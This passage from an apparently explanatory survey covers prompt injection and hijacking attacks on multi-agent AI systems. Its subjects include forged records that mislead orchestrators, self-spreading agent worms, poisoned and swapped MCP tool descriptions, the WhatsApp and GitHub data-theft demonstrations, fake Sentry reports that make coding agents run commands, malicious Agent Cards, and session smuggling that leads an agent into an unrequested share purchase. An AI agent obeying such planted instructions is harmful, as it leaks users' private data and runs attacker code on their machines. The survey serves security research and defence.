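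The table shows how many of 180 questions each system got wrong in the way the forgery intended.

| System | Forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Note from a senior archivist | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Five forged documents together | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Notice of correction | 31 | 128 | Not tested |
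| Codex | Note from a senior archivist | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Five forged documents together | 99 | 122 | Not tested |
| Codex | Notice of correction | 172 | 180 | Not tested |

An open instruction to the reader, by contrast, failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried it. The strong models in the table were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weaker ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Delegation did little harm when the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, so the reader's weakness matters more than the handover. But a strong reader does not guarantee protection, since Codex accepted the notice of correction nearly every time without any help. When the two clues were removed, both systems almost always accepted the notice, whichever model read it.

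In the test with five forged documents, Claude Opus 5 pointed out the missing reference line all 180 times when it opened the files itself. Claude Code's records of what the orchestrator received show that Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries mentioned the problem only 96 times. The orchestrator still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases, so it was also too ready to accept a report that contained a warning. The missing warnings may not fully explain the wrong answers, because the sub-agent left out the warning even more often with the archivist's note, where the omission did not predict wrong answers.

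The experiment measured wrong answers and did not involve running hostile code. Wang and Mannby also required the orchestrators to delegate, which they might not do in ordinary use. But the result bears directly on control flow, because an orchestrator that accepts a false claim about the state of its work will choose its next step based on that claim.

### How a hijack lasts and grows

Everything described so far happens within a single request. In July 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published pajaMAS, a set of demonstrations in which the attack outlasts the request or reinforces itself. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* describes small systems built with Google's Agent Development Kit, with an orchestrator, a web agent and a code-running agent. The demonstrations show that an attack is possible but don't measure how often it works.

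In one demonstration, an attacker poisons the memory of a web agent that has a tool for saving the user's preferences. The user sends the agent to a page that contains a false preference about how to handle code on websites, and the agent saves it. Later the user asks about an unrelated page on birds that contains code, and the saved preference leads the web agent to pass this code directly to the code-running agent. Because the attack is split across two pages, a filter that examines one page at a time would examine only half of it at once.

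Models can be trained to put their standing instructions first, but memory weakens this defence too. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* points out that this training does not directly address text that an agent saves to a file and the system later loads automatically. Once loaded, the text may be among the standing instructions.

Cycles, or loops in the graph, make a hijack grow. These systems easily acquire them. For example, the web agent can call the code-running agent, which can create a web page, which the web agent can then visit. In the demonstration, a first page contains code that creates a second page when it runs. A comment in the code sends the web agent to the second page, which plants the false preference. From then on, any page containing code can trigger the attack. Nobody could have checked the second page in advance, because it did not exist when the user made the request.

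Agents with no connection in the graph can also affect one another through a shared folder, database or web address. Triedman and colleagues saw this happen by accident when they asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file in the same folder as several attack files. After finishing, the system looked around the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it. Trail of Bits argues that agents sharing an environment can form a multi-agent system in this way, even if nobody designed one. A diagram of which agents may message which will then leave out some of the routes an attack can take.

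For the same reason, an attacker can easily avoid a check that covers only one route to an agent. In another demonstration, the web agent has a tool that uses a second model to screen text from web pages. The attacker puts the instruction in the part of the web address after the hash sign, which the tool never screens. People and agents pass addresses between sessions, so an address can also carry the instruction into later ones.

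### Text that copies itself

A hijack can reach more agents if the injected text makes each agent repeat it. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari compared their self-replicating injection with a version that only told the first agent to pass on an order. When each agent saw only part of its predecessors' messages, the version without copying rarely got past the second agent. Copying helped less when all agents shared the full history. In larger teams with this setup, it made data theft less successful, probably because each agent had to reproduce the text as well as do its part of the theft.

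The researchers also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents who talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. All 10 agents in the smallest town were infected by about the fifth turn, and all 50 in the largest by about the eleventh. The infection spread this way only when the infecting text also inflated the scores agents used to choose which memories to recall. Otherwise, the infection soon died out.

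Another early study, Morris II, used email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve them when writing new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the worm's text survived a chain of 20 assistants nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Morris II study took place in a controlled setting, not on public email systems.

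Two studies from 2026 tested newer agents and reached rather different conclusions about the danger. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's machine and talks to people and other agents through messaging services. On a private network, one message could lead an agent to write the attacker's text into the configuration file it loads at the start of every session. The agent then followed the instructions each time it started and passed them on to agents it met. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. The worm spread through up to five agents in a row, and chains broke mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations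 the team examined had the necessary controls switched on.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, call the risk "real but currently limited". They had a language model rewrite candidate texts over many generations, kept those that spread best, and tested them in a chain of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. The texts asked for actions ranging from leaving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Once established, they spread from one agent to the next at a fairly steady rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped the spread almost entirely, even after the team tried to evolve texts that could overcome it.

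The researchers put the text into the first agent's instructions themselves, so their results don't measure how hard it is to get in from a web page. When texts had to travel through posts on a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, ordinary ones failed to spread, and the researchers found no very successful case on the real site. In both studies, however, it mattered where an agent saved the text. In *Mind Viruses*, 55% of attempts to pass the text on succeeded when it was in a file that the system loads into the agent's instructions. Only 17% succeeded when it was in another file, mostly because the agent never brought it up.

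False information spreads more easily than instructions because no agent has to agree to do anything unusual. In a simulated chain, Wang and Mannby had an attacker mislead a worker agent, which then reported to an aggregator, an agent that draws a conclusion from other agents' reports. The five aggregators tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were never wrong when the worker had not been misled, but they repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. They could not have done much better without access to the source, and giving them that access removed the errors.

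### A new class of attack or a kind of prompt injection?

Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as a new class of attack. Paul and Nandy similarly call prompt injection in multi-agent systems a distinct category of failure, because it depends on messages between agents and the trust agents place in them. Trail of Bits regards the attack as a variant of prompt injection that targets control flow.

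The main experimental argument for a new class of attack is that the older injection templates succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, while the false errors succeeded 45% to 64% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison used only three older templates, and a text written for this particular job would be expected to do better. In a Crew AI transcript that Triedman and colleagues published, the false error also specifies which agent to call and what that agent should do, which makes it an injected instruction in the form of an error message. The experiment cannot separate the effect of imitating metadata from that of better wording. Doing so would require testing the same instruction with and without the false error.

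Attackers can also change the sequence of actions of a single agent. *WebTrap* (2026) describes an attack that makes a browser agent leave the user's task, complete the attacker's goal, and then return to finish the task. Triedman and colleagues' formal definition would exclude this attack even in a team, because the definition requires the redirection to last until the end of the trace. This requirement seems too narrow, since a hijack is harder to notice when the agent still finishes the user's task.

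The best evidence that multi-agent systems add a new weakness is a failure that remains even when every agent is secure by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's plan before it reads any outside text. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. However, the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its plan included an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

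Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It requires one agent's data to become another agent's instructions, which can't happen with a single agent. Trail of Bits is therefore right about how the attack gets in, and Triedman and colleagues are right that protecting each agent separately leaves a gap. How much that gap matters depends on the attack. The same protection blocked the *OMNI-LEAK* attack in all five trials because it has to take over the database agent before it can reach anything else.

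## How can a connected tool take over an agent?

A malicious tool can act through its description before the agent calls it, unlike a malicious web page, which can hijack an agent only if the agent opens it. The software that carries tool calls can also contain ordinary bugs, some of which let an attacker run code without misleading a model. Each of the seven attacks in the table exploits a different assumption that users or developers make about tools.

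| Attack | How it works | What the attacker needs | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description contains instructions to the model | A user who connects the attacker's server | A description only describes |
| Cross-server shadowing | One server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool | Both servers in the same context window | A server affects only its own tools |
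| Rug pull | A server changes its tools after the user approves them | A client that does not check for changes | The approved tool is the one that runs later |
| Name collision | A malicious tool or server has the same name as a trusted one, or nearly the same | A client that offers both to the model | A name identifies a tool |
| Unchecked parameters | Software passes an input to the operating system or a database without checking it | Some influence over the input | Inputs are harmless |
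| Instructions in results | An honest tool returns text that the attacker wrote | Somewhere to post text that the tool will fetch | A trusted tool returns trustworthy text |
| Open local endpoint | A program on the user's machine accepts commands without a login | A web page or program running on that machine | Only the user can reach the user's own machine |

### Instructions hidden in a description

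The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a test in which researchers connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read two files, one with login details for other MCP servers and one with a private key for accessing remote machines, and to put their contents in an extra text field of the tool call. Cursor's agent read the files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box did not show the stolen key.

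The attack worked because many clients showed users a short summary of each tool but gave the model the full description. An attacker can also hide text in the tool's schema, which can include a separate description of each input that the model also reads. A client that checks only the main description would miss this text. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists hiding text in the schema as a separate threat.

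A poisoned tool description can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that tells the model to wait until the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you", and then send the attacker the whole conversation so far. The trigger can also be a type of data, such as a project name or an access key, so that the attacker receives mostly valuable conversations. A brief trial of the tool would probably not reveal the attack.

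Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to two servers at once, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about how to use the email tool. Cursor's agent then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user specified another recipient, and never mentioned the change outside the tool call. This attack, called cross-server shadowing, worked even though the malicious server had no access to email and the agent never had to call its tool. The agent reads both servers' tool descriptions in one context window, so a user who reviews each server's permissions separately will not see what one server can make the agent do with another.

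### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days later, Invariant Labs combined shadowing with a rug pull in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which appears to be the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA later cited. The user has connected an agent to a trusted server that can read and send WhatsApp messages. The user then adds a second server, which offers a fact of the day. Its description is harmless, and the user approves it.

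The second time the fact server starts, it supplies a different description, and the client does not notify the user of the change. The new description contains a false technical rule that every WhatsApp message must go through a certain phone number, with the user's recent chats attached. When the user later asks the agent to message a friend, the agent follows this rule and calls the trusted WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and whatever chat history is already in its context window.

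Cursor still asks the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation box is misleading. It shows a phone number instead of a contact's name, and many users would not recognise the number as wrong. The message looks like a short greeting because a long run of spaces pushes the stolen chats far to the right, and the interface hides the scroll bar.

The attack did not compromise the WhatsApp server, and WhatsApp's encryption did not help because the agent was reading messages on the user's behalf. Isolating the fact server from the rest of the machine would not have helped either, since its code did nothing harmful. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of each approved description to detect changes. Pinning would have exposed the switch, but it does not protect against a description that is malicious from the start and that the user approves without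 reading.

Invariant Labs then showed that the attacker did not need the fact server. The attacker sends the target a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent reads it when it lists recent chats. This attack obtained the user's contacts, but it was harder to carry out. The first wording failed, so the researchers made the message imitate the end of a record in the tool's output, so that the rest appeared to come from outside the message. They suspect that models are trained to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, and note that results are also less prominent in the context window. They did not test either explanation. If they are right, a poisoned description is more useful to an attacker than a poisoned result, but harder to deliver.

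### Hostile text from an honest tool

Invariant Labs' next case, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), needed only one server, GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub is a website where developers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by filing an "issue". The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a game and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop through the server. They filed a malicious issue on the game's repository, then had the user ask the agent to look at the open issues.

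The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, read the issue and followed its instructions. It read the user's private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the game's public repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

The agent used each tool for its normal purpose. The weakness was a broad access grant that covered both the public repository, where strangers can write, and the private ones. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison points out that this single server supplied all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many choose "always allow" and stop watching.

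GitHub could not fix this by correcting its server's code, because the code had no flaw. A narrower access token would have kept the agent out of the private repositories. Invariant Labs suggests a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session; the company sells a product for enforcing such limits. In August, GitHub (2025) announced a more limited safeguard, which scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and other secrets. It would probably not have stopped this leak, because a salary or a plan to move abroad does not look like a password.

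In June 2026 the company Tenet Security applied the same idea to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry often includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls this attack "agentjacking".

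The attacker's report contains a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error, including a command to run. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's permissions. This can give the attacker cloud and GitHub credentials and the addresses of private repositories.

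Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. The newest models did far better on the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted, but Tenet's text doesn't openly give orders. It imitates a trusted source, as Wang and Mannby's forged records do. Tenet's 85% figure combines several products, so it does not show how vulnerable any one model is.

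Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept false reports. These are potential targets, as the count does not show how many of them let an agent read Sentry and run commands. Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents, presents agentjacking as a new class of attack, but it works by indirect prompt injection through a tool's results. It is unusual in how easily an attacker can deliver it to thousands of organisations.

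Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. An attacker could easily avoid the filter by using different text. Sentry has a point, because it has to accept reports from strangers' browsers and cannot tell which errors really happened. Its MCP server could still separate the reported text from Sentry's own advice, so that an attacker's text would no longer look like that advice, though a model might still follow the command.

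Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes a follow-up that Tenet published in August. In this attack, the hijacked agent uses its existing access to reroute a company's email and web traffic around the firewall. It can also leave instructions in its own configuration, memory and tools, so the attacker keeps access after the first task ends.

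### Ordinary software flaws

Some attacks on this layer exploit old kinds of programming mistake that an attacker can reach through the agent. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* argues that many known flaws in databases and other internal systems go unexploited for years because outsiders cannot reach them. An agent that turns incoming text into database calls can give outsiders that access. In Trend Micro's demonstration, the attack encrypted every email address in a customer table with the attacker's key.

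The mistake can also be in the client. For example, the publicly catalogued flaw CVE-2025-6514 was in mcp-remote, a program that connects local AI applications to remote MCP servers. When a user connects to a server that requires a login, the server supplies the address of the login page. Vulnerable versions of mcp-remote passed this address on without checking it properly, so a malicious server could put a command in the address and the user's machine would run it. The flaw did not depend on the model, which plays no part in the login. Shen and colleagues say it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments.

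Another common mistake is leaving local endpoints open. An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests, and developers often leave out the login if only programs on the same machine can reach it. But a web page runs its scripts on the visitor's machine, so it may be able to reach the endpoint too. MCP Inspector, the MCP project's tool for testing servers, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-49596). Part of the Inspector runs locally and starts MCP servers on request. Before version 0.14.1, it did not check who was making the request, so a malicious page in the developer's browser could make it start any program the attacker chose. The fix added a secret token and a check on where requests come from.

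A year later, Microsoft (2026) disclosed a similar weakness in AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface for building multi-agent systems with the AutoGen framework. Microsoft calls the attack AutoJack. It combines three mistakes in the endpoint through which AutoGen Studio starts MCP servers:

- The endpoint accepted only connections that appeared to come from the same machine. This was meant to keep out malicious websites, but an agent's browser also runs on that machine.
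- AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped this endpoint because the endpoint was supposed to perform its own check, which nobody had written. Turning on the login feature therefore made no difference.
- The request itself specified which program to start, and AutoGen Studio did not check that the program was an MCP server.

In Microsoft's test, a user asked a browsing agent to summarise a web page. When the agent's browser loaded the page, a script on it connected to AutoGen Studio, which started the calculator under the developer's account. An attacker could have chosen a more harmful program. Microsoft's explanation of the first mistake is not entirely convincing, because a browser normally reports the address of the page that makes a connection, whether a person or an agent is controlling it.

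Loading the page was enough to trigger the attack, even if the model followed no instructions from it. Training models to resist injection would therefore not have stopped the attack once the agent had opened the page. AutoGen's developers fixed the main version by requiring the normal login and no longer accepting the program's name in the connection request. Microsoft also advises developers to restrict which programs an agent system can start, and to run browsing agents under a separate user account or on a separate machine.

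Few people were exposed. Microsoft said the vulnerable code had never been in a release on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, but The Hacker News (2026) found it there in two pre-release builds, which were still available at the time. A standard installation ignores pre-releases, so the only people at risk were those who had deliberately chosen one of these builds or had built the program from its development code.

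OSV's *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a WhatsApp MCP server that accepted local requests without a login before version 0.2.1. Any program running under the user's account could send WhatsApp messages through it. The server also did not restrict which files a caller could attach, so the program could send out the user's private files.

### Web pages that offer tools

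All the poisoned descriptions so far required the user to connect a server. WebMCP, a newer interface, lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. An airline's page might offer a tool for searching flights, so that the agent does not have to fill in a form designed for people. A malicious page can offer a poisoned tool without persuading anyone to install it.

Google's Chrome team (2026) warned developers in June about two ways to attack agents through WebMCP. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, inputs or description. An honest site's tool can also return instructions that somebody else wrote, for instance in a user comment. The team notes that web pages could already inject instructions into agents without WebMCP. The new interface gives attackers another place to put them, and a model may take them more seriously there if Invariant Labs is right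 about tool descriptions. A page can also add or replace tools while the agent is working, so checking them only at the start of a session is not enough.

In separate guidance for websites, updated in September, Chrome (2026) advises developers to label tools that return text from outsiders. An agent could then treat that text more cautiously, but a malicious site can leave the label out, and an agent's developer has to decide how the agent responds to the label. Chrome also says that prompt injection attacks on the web are increasing.

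### How often do these attacks work?

Most of the demonstrations above show that an attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured success rates for 17 types of attack, which they sort into four "surfaces": the client (how user requests become tool calls), the protocol (messages in transit), the server (malicious tools and their results) and the host (the machine and the software that connects it to servers).

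For the February 2026 version of their paper, the researchers tried each attack 15 times on each product it applied to. They tested Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with automatic model selection. The table shows average success rates without added defences.

| Surface | Types of attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 4 | 33% | 67% | 80% |
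| Protocol | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | 7 | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| Host | 4 | 58% | 75% | 82% |

The averages are a poor guide to the risk of hijacking because they combine very different failures. Claude Desktop's 33% on the client surface comes entirely from a test in which an outdated configuration file stopped the software from working. It resisted both kinds of attack meant to mislead the model every time. The 100% for protocol attacks shows that all three products lacked certain protections, but the researchers could already intercept unencrypted messages or redirect a web address to the user's own machine, and a real attacker would first have to gain that ability.

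Some individual success rates are also misleading. Indirect prompt injection had a 0% success rate against OpenAI's product, but the agent did try to carry out the planted command and failed only because the file path was wrong. The data theft test succeeded every time on all three products, but it leaked only a list of the available tools, which the user's own prompt had asked for.

In the name-collision tests, all three products chose a malicious tool over a legitimate one with a very similar name in all 15 trials. In at least one case the two tools had identical descriptions, so the model had little basis for choosing correctly. The products also always preferred a malicious tool whose description closely matched the user's request. Yang and colleagues call this "tool poisoning", whereas Invariant Labs uses that term for hidden instructions. Rug pulls succeeded in 93% of trials on Claude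 Desktop and Cursor and 73% on OpenAI's platform.

Products differed most when a server had a flaw that let a tool input run commands on the machine. Claude Desktop refused to exploit it in every trial, while the other two ran the commands every time. A cautious model can therefore make up for a badly written server, at least against an attack it recognises.

The researchers also tested two added defences against 11 of the attacks. MCIP, which uses a second model to judge tool calls, stopped 18% of attacks on average, and FAN, which relies mainly on fixed rules, stopped 29%. With MCIP switched on, one form of tool shadowing succeeded more often on OpenAI's platform, in 13 of 15 trials instead of 8, though with so few trials the increase may be due to chance.

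GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and newer models would probably refuse more of the planted instructions. They would have less advantage against the other attacks, because even a very capable model cannot tell from identical descriptions which of two tools is genuine, and it cannot refuse a request that bypasses the model and goes straight to an open local endpoint.

### Sorting the threats by remedy

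Shen and colleagues group threats by the kind of defence they call for, which is more useful to a developer than a list of attack names. They began with everything an attacker might control in MCP, compared the results with existing security frameworks, and kept only threats that somebody had shown to work in a laboratory or in practice, which left 38 threats in five groups.

| Group | Threats | Examples | Main defence |
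|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated descriptions and names | 6 | Tool poisoning, name collisions | Check and clean the text that describes tools |
| Prompt injection and broken boundaries | 6 | Instructions in results, command injection | Keep outside content apart from instructions |
| Identity, trust and supply chain | 12 | Rug pulls, false servers | Signed descriptions and proof of identity |
| Access control and drifting goals | 8 | Excessive permissions, careless approval | Enforce limits outside the model |
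| Data theft and overuse of resources | 6 | Leaks through tool calls, runaway costs | Monitor data flows and set quotas |

The catalogue's evidence is uneven. Shen and colleagues treat a data theft through GitHub's MCP server as confirmed in real use, but it appears to be the Invariant Labs demonstration, which the researchers ran on repositories they had prepared. The boundaries between groups are also unclear. Shen and colleagues put traditional web flaws in the third group in the text but in the second group in the catalogue's table.

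A single attack can involve several groups. The WhatsApp demonstration used a poisoned description from the first group, a rug pull from the third, a misleading approval box from the fourth and a leak from the fifth. A defence at any of these points might have stopped it, but attackers can drop a step that no longer works. If a client pins descriptions, the attacker can supply a malicious one from the beginning, or send a WhatsApp message instead of using a malicious server. A limit on where the agent may send private messages would cover all three versions, because each ends by sending the user's data to a number the user did not choose.

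## How can one agent hijack another?

A malicious remote agent can start an attack as a malicious tool does, with a description that enters another model's context window before any work begins. Unlike a web page, the agent can then read the reply, change its approach and try again. Attackers can publish such an agent and wait for an orchestrator to choose it, or take over one that the orchestrator already trusts.

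### How an orchestrator finds and trusts an agent

An orchestrator needs a web address to read an Agent Card, and A2A does not prescribe how to get one. The address may come from a developer's settings or a registry (a searchable list of agents), or the orchestrator can try the path where cards usually sit on a domain. The card has 14 fields, eight of them required. Most hold technical details, but the agent's name, description and skills are free text. According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), the orchestrator then puts this text into its model's context window, and the model decides, with no person reviewing the card, whether to send the agent work. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat the card as untrusted input because the client has no other source for where to send the work.

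The card's claims about skills are also hard to check. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that every field describing a skill is the agent's own assertion. A company can sign its card, but the signature proves only who published it. The orchestrator cannot watch the agent at work either, because A2A hides the internal workings of remote agents. This lets companies cooperate without revealing trade secrets, but it also means that a fake tax adviser could copy a customer's accounts and return invented advice without causing a protocol error.

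Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for cards on 36.1 million web domains and found only 310 valid ones. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, so many agents are probably on private networks or in registries that the scan did not cover. Two people read each card and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its marketing text included an instruction to readers to recommend that agent first. The reviewers judged only the text, so they would have rated a well-written card for a dishonest agent as benign.

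### Cards that win work and cards that give orders

Exaggerated claims in an agent's card can be enough to divert work to it. *Agent In the Middle*, by the security company LevelBlue, describes a test with four dummy agents, one of which converted currencies. Another claimed to be good at everything, and its card included an instruction to always choose it. When the user asked for an exchange rate, the orchestrator's model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate but chose the one that claimed to be good at everything. An attacker controlling that agent would receive the user's data and could return a false rate. LevelBlue reported a single run with an unnamed model, so the test shows only that the attack can work.

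A card can also contain instructions unrelated to choosing an agent. In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen, a researcher at the security company Zenity, traces the problem to developers who copy the text of an outside agent's card into the orchestrator's own instructions. Cohen demonstrated data theft, phishing, denial of service and spread to other parts of the system, all while the system appeared normal to the user. Cohen also describes a way to get the malicious agent installed by exploiting people's trust in language models and the models' tendency to make things up.

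Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) follows one such theft step by step in a simulated hotel booking:

1. The orchestrator collects the cards of all its remote agents and stores them. The hotel agent's description contains hidden instructions.
2. Later, a user asks for a booking and supplies a name, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The orchestrator gives its model the request, the full text of every stored card and a list of tools, one of which can send data to any web address.
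4. The model plans two actions. It first sends the whole booking request to the attacker's address, then passes the job to the hotel agent as usual.
5. The orchestrator's software carries out both.

The theft happens before the hotel agent receives any work, and the booking can still go ahead. Since the model reads every stored card, a poisoned card could presumably affect a request that the orchestrator sends to another agent, as in cross-server shadowing. The attack also depended on the general tool for sending data. An orchestrator that could only delegate tasks could not have sent the data directly to the attacker's address, though it could still have given the data to a malicious hotel agent. Keysight, which sells a product that simulates this attack, does not report how often the attack succeeds.

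Developers can have a second model inspect each card before the orchestrator reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built such a checker, which also looks for missing fields and disguised characters. They grouped ten kinds of manipulation by whether they influence the choice of agent, misrepresent its abilities or evade checks. Some are hard to detect with fixed rules. For example, a card can list two skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together, or include a request for the checking model to approve it.

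Results depended heavily on the checking model. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that the reviewers distrusted, but it also flagged about 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the harmless cards, which would make it useless for automatic admission. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the attacks that the researchers inserted into real cards, with one false alarm in 60. On a separate set of 260 invented malicious cards, detection ranged from 26% with Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to 92% with GPT-5.5. The researchers did not test whether the cards would have fooled an orchestrator, or whether an attacker who knew about the checker could evade it.

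### Extra turns that the user never sees

A remote agent with an honest-looking card can wait to attack until a task has begun. A2A lets it pause the task to ask for more information, so a mid-task exchange looks normal. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the abuse of this exchange "agent session smuggling". The orchestrator sends an ordinary request, and the remote agent inserts extra questions or instructions before returning the expected answer.

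Unit 42 demonstrated this with a financial assistant that had access to a user's portfolio and a malicious research assistant that supplied market news. In the first demonstration, the user looked at the portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the request for news to the research assistant, which replied with a series of seemingly harmless clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its standing instructions, its tools and its whole conversation with the user. The log has 17 entries between the request for news and the final answer.

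In the second demonstration, the research assistant added processing requirements to the same kind of request. These led the financial assistant to use its share-trading tool to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The user still received the news summary. This attack relied on the attacker already knowing which tools the financial assistant had, perhaps from public information or the first attack.

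Unit 42 could see the extra exchanges because it used a developer's interface that displays every internal step. An ordinary chat window would probably show only the final answer. Each question in the first attack could seem reasonable by itself, so a filter that examined one message at a time might miss the pattern. Unit 42 suggests comparing the conversation with the user's original request and ending it if the subject drifts. This check might catch a share purchase during a request for news, but it could miss a question about the user's interests, which might look relevant. Unit 42 also recommends asking the user to approve sensitive actions through a channel that the model cannot influence. It did not report testing either defence, and it had not seen the attack in use.

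MCP and A2A differ less in their exposure to this kind of attack than Unit 42 suggests. Unit 42 argues that MCP does not allow the attack, because MCP servers generally keep no history and do not use AI models. However, MCP had sessions until July 2026, its servers can still ask for more information before they finish a call, and an attacker can run a language model behind an MCP server. A2A does make long exchanges between independent agents routine, which gives an attacker more opportunities and makes extra questions less suspicious.

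### Weaknesses that remain when everybody follows the rules

Unit 42 says its attack exploits trust between agents and reveals no flaw in A2A. Lotfi and colleagues looked for flaws in the A2A specification, assuming that every party, including the attacker, followed every rule and turned on every optional safeguard. They used language models to help turn version 1.0 of the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 moves between them, then searched the map for routes to a security failure. Their software accepted 15 distinct candidates, and manual review reduced these to 11.

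One of the 11 concerns the identifier that A2A uses to group related tasks into a conversation. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but doesn't tie the conversation to a client, so anyone with client access who knows the identifier can start a task in another client's conversation. The remote agent may use the victim's earlier messages in its answer, and the intruder's messages stay in the history, where they can affect the victim's later tasks. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule for A2A conversations similar to MCP's ownership check on handles. The attacker must still obtain the identifier, which may be difficult if it is long and random.

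Another weakness appears when agents pass work along a chain. Suppose a user's agent delegates to a malicious agent, which delegates to a third agent that needs a login to an outside service. The third agent's request for credentials travels back along the chain to the user, but A2A does not record who made it or on whose behalf, so it seems to come from the user's own agent. If the user's credentials travel down the same chain, the malicious agent in the middle can keep a copy and use it later. Each agent can identify only its immediate caller, so the last one cannot check that the task began with the user.

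Lotfi and colleagues used formal models, which a computer can test for contradictions, to confirm these two weaknesses and the lack of any check on claimed skills. They did not attack running products, whose developers may have added checks that the specification does not require. Two of the 11 weaknesses can only stall work. The team reported the conversation and credential problems to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

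### Taking over an agent that others trust

An attacker can use one agent against another without A2A. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) of Pillar Security describes two agents that worked on the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. One sorted incoming pull requests, which anybody could submit. The other was more powerful and started only when a trusted member of the project posted a comment addressed to it. But the sorting agent posted comments from an account with trusted status. If text in a stranger's pull request could make it post a comment addressed to the second agent, that agent would start with the stranger's instructions.

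Lisichkin built a copy of this arrangement and successfully attacked it. The sorting agent ignored the planted request at first, but complied after Lisichkin presented it as a step in the project's own review procedure. The second agent could then give the attacker an access token to edit other people's comments and fake an automated reviewer's approval of malicious code.

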